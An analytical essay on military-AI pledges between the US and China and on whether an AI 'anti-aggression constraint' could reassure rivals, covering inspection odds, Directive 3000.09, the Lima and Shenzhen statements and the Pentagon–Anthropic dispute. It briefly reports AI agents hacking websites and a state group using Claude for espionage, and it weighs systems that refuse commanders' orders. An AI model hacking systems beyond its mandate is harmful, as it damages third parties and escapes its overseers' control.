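Suppose this rival starts out thinking that the other state is as likely as not to be aggressive, and that an aggressive state would be hiding an unconstrained system. If inspectors with an even chance of finding a hidden system find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate of the chance of aggression to a third, because half of the aggressive states would have been caught and all of the peaceful ones would have passed. A third is the most this rival would tolerate, so the inspectors need to catch at least half of all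 cheats. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was coming, it would tolerate only a 10% chance of aggression, and the inspectors would need to catch 89% of cheats.

| Chance that inspectors would find a hidden system | Rival's estimate of aggression after a clean inspection |
| --- | --- |
| No inspection | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |

Several weak checks can together be as effective as one strong check if they fail for different reasons. Six methods that each caught 30% of cheats would together catch about 88%, provided that evading one did not make it easier to evade the others. Baker and colleagues call their six methods largely independent. The three that rely on people are probably less independent, since a police state that frightens its whistleblowers also frightens the staff whom inspectors interview.

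The calculations also overstate the value of inspection because they assume that every aggressive state is already cheating, when a patient one would wait. If only half of aggressive states were hiding something now, and inspectors caught half of those, a clean inspection would lower the rival's estimate that the state is aggressive to 43%, not 33%. Inspections would have to continue so that the rival could find out when the state stopped complying. Their main value might then be early warning, because a government that expelled the inspectors would alert its rival, perhaps months before it could use its systems to attack.

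Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors already do. This rule is simple to apply, but it is not always correct. A state might refuse inspections because the inspectors had learned too much about its air defences, or because it suspected them of spying for a coup. Iraq obstructed its inspectors for the second reason, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that it no longer had.

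## Government pledges on military AI and how rivals responded

No government has announced an anti-aggression constraint on its military AI. If one has adopted such a limit in secret, it can't have reassured rivals, who don't know about it. The closest evidence comes from milder limits that governments have announced since 2012, all of which concern how much a machine may do without a person.

| Pledge | What it promises | Who could drop it |
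| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | People keep an appropriate degree of judgement over autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Armed forces use AI lawfully, test it and supervise it | Any endorsing state, for itself |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government |
| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | On the American account, no major military operation starts without a human | Either government |

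A president who ordered an unprovoked invasion and personally approved every strike would keep all four promises. The pledges could even conflict with an anti-aggression constraint, since a system that refuses a commander's order takes away some of the control they reserve for people. The pledges are still useful evidence of what happens when a government announces a limit on military AI that requires little sacrifice and that outsiders can hardly check.

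### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban any weapon or say which levels are appropriate. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

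The directive does not require the senior review for human-supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base from incoming missiles. It therefore restricts this kind of defence less than attack, as an anti-aggression constraint would. But the exemption depends on what the weapon does in battle, regardless of who started the war, so a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at an invasion fleet qualifies, as does one that guards a home port.

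Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive also does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. They say that such systems are already in use and already influence decisions to kill. The directive would not cover an AI that drafted the timetable for an invasion.

*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals, takes military AI and autonomy as its first case study. It lists unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI among the ways a state can tie its hands. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons constrains the United States only weakly, because the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress and few voters would notice. The reviews it requires take time and money, but like other spending on testing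 they are weak evidence of peaceful intent. Rivals can read the directive but not the reviews, so they cannot tell whether a given weapon passed a strict review, a lenient one or none.

In April 2018 China told UN talks in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to go beyond their instructions, which few armies would want. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient, and in December 2023 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. The United States voted for that resolution, then against a similar one in 2025. It faced little visible penalty for the change, so such votes may do little to constrain states.

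Chinese military writers remained interested in AI throughout. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, and finds that they see AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a congressional commission that Beijing thinks it must modernise its forces in stages to keep pace with changes in warfare. The first finding suggests ambition and the second suggests fear, but the same officer could feel both. Neither finding shows how China responded to the directive itself. China may never have believed the directive, or may have believed it and thought it irrelevant.

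### A declaration that the main rivals did not join

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Endorsing states say they will use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test their systems and keep the ability to switch off any that act in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

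The declaration's most specific promise, in the February 2023 text, was to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed in November left this out. In April, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had called the declaration a good step but warned that it could "die on the vine" without a serious American effort (CNAS, 2023).

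Most of the states that endorsed the declaration were friendly to the United States. It had 47 endorsements by late 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, gives a count of 54 supporters besides the United States in May 2026. The list had grown slowly since the first rush, and China and Russia had not joined.

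Joining a pledge on military AI would have provided little evidence about a state's intentions. Suppose a government thinks a rival has a one-in-three chance of being benign, and that 90% of benign states and 80% of hostile ones would sign. A signature raises the estimate from 33% to 36%, while a refusal lowers it to 20%. Refusing to sign a pledge that demands little can therefore be stronger evidence of hostility than signing it is of benign intent.

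Even that inference is weak here, because Beijing had other reasons to refuse a text written in Washington. The same week in The Hague, China signed a separate call for responsible military AI from a summit hosted by the Netherlands. It declined to sign the more detailed text at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign.

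The declaration also addresses a different worry from the one in China's published position. In a paper submitted to a UN arms conference in December 2021, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The American declaration calls for systems that are lawful, well tested and well supervised, and better testing usually makes a weapon more effective. A Chinese planner who feared American superiority could fully believe the declaration and feel no safer. Washington reacted similarly to Khrushchev's troop cuts, accepting that they were real but continuing to worry about missiles.

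### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. CNAS describes the agreement as the result of a year of grinding diplomacy and paraphrases it as a promise that humans, rather than AI, would always make the final decision.

If only the final decision belongs to a person, AI could still detect an apparent attack, judge how likely it was to be real and give the president ten minutes to choose between two options. "Human control" might require more than that, but the leaders did not define it. Unlike China's older promise not to use nuclear weapons first, the Lima statement covers only who decides to use them, not when they may be used.

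Both leaders gave up almost nothing by making the statement, since neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. Under signalling theory, it is therefore almost worthless as evidence of peaceful intent. An aggressive leader would insist on the same control, perhaps more firmly. But each government has good reason to believe the other's promise, even though neither can inspect the other's command system, because keeping it serves each side's own interest.

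This limit also drew the strongest response from a rival. China, which had not joined the American declaration, accepted it in the Lima statement. That statement was mutual from the start, included no inspections and did not require either country to give up any weapons. These features make a pledge easy for a rival to accept, but they also mean that it reveals little.

Little followed in the next year and a half. CNAS reports that China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that they did not discuss it in depth and held no further talks before May 2026. Stokes and Remler wanted experts from both countries to work out what human control of nuclear weapons would mean in practice. Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. The law makes the American half of the pledge a little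 harder to abandon, but Beijing learns no more from it about how the system works.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, limits on military AI can also come from the companies that build it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It includes a project to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to add permission for "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts.

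That requirement conflicted with the AI company Anthropic's terms for supplying its model Claude to the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law did not yet account for what AI surveillance could do. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces used what they bought.

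On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement protected the same two principles. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case went on.

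Anthropic's dispute with the government is the best recent evidence of how long a supplier's limits last when its most powerful customer objects, although neither limit concerned who starts a war and the company did not claim a right to veto particular operations. The government looked for another supplier and punished Anthropic. The courts had to decide whether that punishment was lawful, but nobody argued that the armed forces had to buy a model with limits on it. A refusal to plan invasions would be just as vulnerable to this pressure if it existed only because a company had trained it into its product.

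For a rival, the dispute is better evidence that this administration would resist an anti-aggression constraint than that it plans aggression. A peaceful government might also want full control over its weapons, because it would not want a software company to decide during a war what counted as permissible defence.

The dispute was public, however, and foreign governments learned within hours that the Pentagon wanted a limit removed and what it was prepared to do to achieve that. Even if an American limit is easy to remove, it may still be useful to a rival as a warning, as long as removing it causes a public dispute like this one.

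The Decoder reports that researchers at the American think tank CSET, who analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces, think conflicts with companies such as Anthropic are weakening the American position against China. If they are right, Beijing would welcome Anthropic's limits as a handicap for the United States, which fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model.

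Hegseth went further in a speech on 30 September, announcing plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. A law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive, so a rival looking for signs of durable limits would learn more from whether Congress passes Kelly's bills than from another policy statement.

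### The US–China dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

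The channel could help after an attack that nobody ordered. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to CSET's brief, a direct line to Moscow similarly benefited the United States after the Cuban missile crisis.

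An anti-aggression constraint would give such a channel more to handle. If a supposedly constrained system attacked a foreign network, its owner would call to say the constraint had failed, but a hostile owner who had switched the constraint off would say the same. The call would help only if the owner could hand over records of what the system had done and who had instructed it. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking more basic questions about what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

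Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Shared testing methods would help modestly in checking any future constraint.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, records three versions from the same interview:

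- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different rules. If a general approved an operation and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets for two days, that would break the first rule, might break the second and would satisfy the third. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same issue of whether a commander must confirm each strike or only the whole operation.

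The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

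The Shenzhen understanding is a weaker costly signal than the Lima statement. Audience costs depend on people being able to say that a leader broke a promise, and it is unclear what the leaders promised in Shenzhen. Either government could let machines choose targets and claim that a human had been involved somewhere. However, the understanding covers conventional forces, where the pressure to hand decisions to machines is greater. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

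There is a precedent for rules that rivals can check themselves. While the leaders met, American and Chinese officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai, where they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports. A captain can see whether the other ship kept its distance, and could check in the same way whether uncrewed boats followed a rule to stay a set distance from foreign warships. The captain could not see whether a human had approved a boat's course.

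The US government sent other messages that week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against them. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent maintained that the race and the military understanding were separate matters.

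Beijing need not accept that separation. CSET's brief uses the term multivalent signalling for sending more than one message at a time, and these messages can reinforce or contradict one another. A state can limit autonomous strikes and still seek permanent superiority, but a government that fears domination will focus more on the drive for superiority, since a dominant power could always put a human in charge of the strike. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI. Concessions based on that confidence would do little to reassure a rival worried about a growing lead.

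### The argument over restraint in Washington

American writers disagreed in 2026 about whether restraint would make the country safer, though they meant different things by "restraint." In a CSIS essay, Lonergan and Jensen argue for restraint as a grand strategy, with fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. They think nuclear weapons keep the United States secure, so China's progress in AI matters only if the gap grows large enough to endanger the country itself. They do not propose limits on what military AI may do.

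Their argument would weaken the security dilemma by reducing the need for reassurance. A state that doesn't feel threatened by a rival's AI can slow its own arming without any signal from the rival. But Beijing would also have to see the change. Lonergan and Jensen themselves point to overseas raids, threats to seize territory and an apparent rise in military operations during the first year of Trump's second term. A Chinese analyst judging American restraint would probably start with those.

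In *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung argue more directly against haste, warning that putting new technologies on the battlefield without redefining American interests and accepting the limits of military force will make the world less stable. Stokes and Remler at CNAS take a middle position. They want talks with China on military AI to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation, and they describe AI's role in the American campaigns against Venezuela and Iran as a sign of American advantage.

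Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July. They argue that China favours international rules on AI for two reasons. In their view, China intends to cheat, knowing that courts will make American companies obey while the Communist Party protects Chinese ones. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it benefits from anything that slows the leading country.

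They also argue that nobody could check compliance with an agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this point and that they edited it. The point is still sound, because software with both civilian and military uses is difficult to inspect. Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

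They propose instead to deny China and its partners chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud access and skilled people, and to develop American AI as fast as possible. They admit that enforcement is weak, citing smuggled servers and Chinese organisations that rented restricted chips through cloud services. The proposal is hard to reconcile with their claim that inspection cannot work for AI. To stop chips from reaching China, Washington has to know where chips are and who is using them, which is much of what an arms inspector would want to know. If such tracking is feasible for export control, some verification is feasible too, though counting chips would not show whether a model refuses to plan an invasion.

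Stokes and Remler had anticipated two of these objections in May. They argue that diplomacy need not lead to accommodation, because talks are also a way to deliver firm warnings and so can strengthen deterrence. Other critics expect an agreement to bind America more than China. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing's record is poor, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. This is a good political defence of talks, but it implies that the United States would give up little in talks of this kind, so China would learn little from them about American intentions.

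Dodge and Hochberg's case is strongest against a treaty that slows American research in return for a Chinese promise. An anti-aggression constraint need not slow research, since the United States could develop AI as fast as Dodge and Hochberg want and still build systems that refuse to start a war. Their point about the rule of law can also support the constraint, because a government that courts and newspapers can embarrass can make more believable promises. The Anthropic case shows a weakness in this argument, as the courts were protecting a company rather than the limit on how its AI could be used.

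One of their historical arguments does apply to the constraint. They say that arms control treaties kept Americans from learning about the weapons they covered, while those who cheated kept learning. An AI system that refuses to plan an unprovoked invasion might also refuse to play the enemy in a war game, and officers who cannot rehearse an enemy's attack will be worse at stopping it. The designers could permit exercises, but then an officer could describe a real plan as an exercise.

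The two sides differ most over what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg treat its aims as settled and hostile, citing its preparations to invade Taiwan and a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations. If they are right, trying to reassure China is pointless. But they also describe a China that knows it is behind, so Glaser's point about states that are both greedy and insecure applies to it. Denying China chips while racing ahead might limit what it can do but also give it more reason to fear the United States. Dodge and Hochberg do not weigh that risk in their article, and the advocates of talks say little about what to do if Beijing signs an agreement and then breaks it.

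### What officials say and what they believe

Most of the recorded reactions to these pledges are speeches, press statements and articles, usually aimed at several audiences. After the September summit, for example, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to 赵's (2026) report for Chinese state television, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. Each government could tell its own public that it had made no concession. If two governments describe even the choice of a word differently, their accounts of an unwritten military understanding deserve at least as much caution.

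Silence is also hard to interpret. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reported Bessent's remarks without including any Russian official's view. Moscow may have been indifferent, approved of the understanding, or been waiting to see what it meant. Russian state media would probably have reported it in much the same way in each case.

Praise after a summit is nearly as uninformative, since most officials who do not feel reassured would praise the meeting too. Trump's own account adds to the doubt. He told NBC that both leaders thought some minimum limits on the technology would be good, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

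Articles by Chinese officers are franker than communiqués, but an officer who wants money for a project has reason to make American AI sound frightening, and censors may keep out views that contradict policy. Americans who report to Congress have similar incentives. Spending is better evidence, because an armed force gives up something else to buy what it wants. The procurement requests that CSET studied include some for drone swarms, tools for making fake video and systems that make decisions on their own. They show that Chinese units were preparing for autonomous warfare while their leaders endorsed human control, but they don't show whether fear or ambition motivated the orders. Open tenders also leave out secret purchases.

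A cleaner test would compare a rival's behaviour before and after a pledge. If Chinese orders for autonomous weapons fell after the United States adopted a limit and rose again when it dropped the limit, that would be fair evidence that the limit had reassured China. The pledges so far are too mild, and overlap too much with chip controls, trade disputes and new weapons programmes, for anyone to isolate their effect.

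States may soon use AI to help interpret each other's signals. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the Chinese armed forces want AI systems that process huge volumes of public information to support strategic decisions, and argues that the United States will therefore have to rethink how it signals. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that such technology could make states worse at sending and reading signals. An American promise of restraint might then reach a Chinese commander as one item in a software summary, alongside the chip rules and the new drone command, and Washington would not know how much weight the software had given it.
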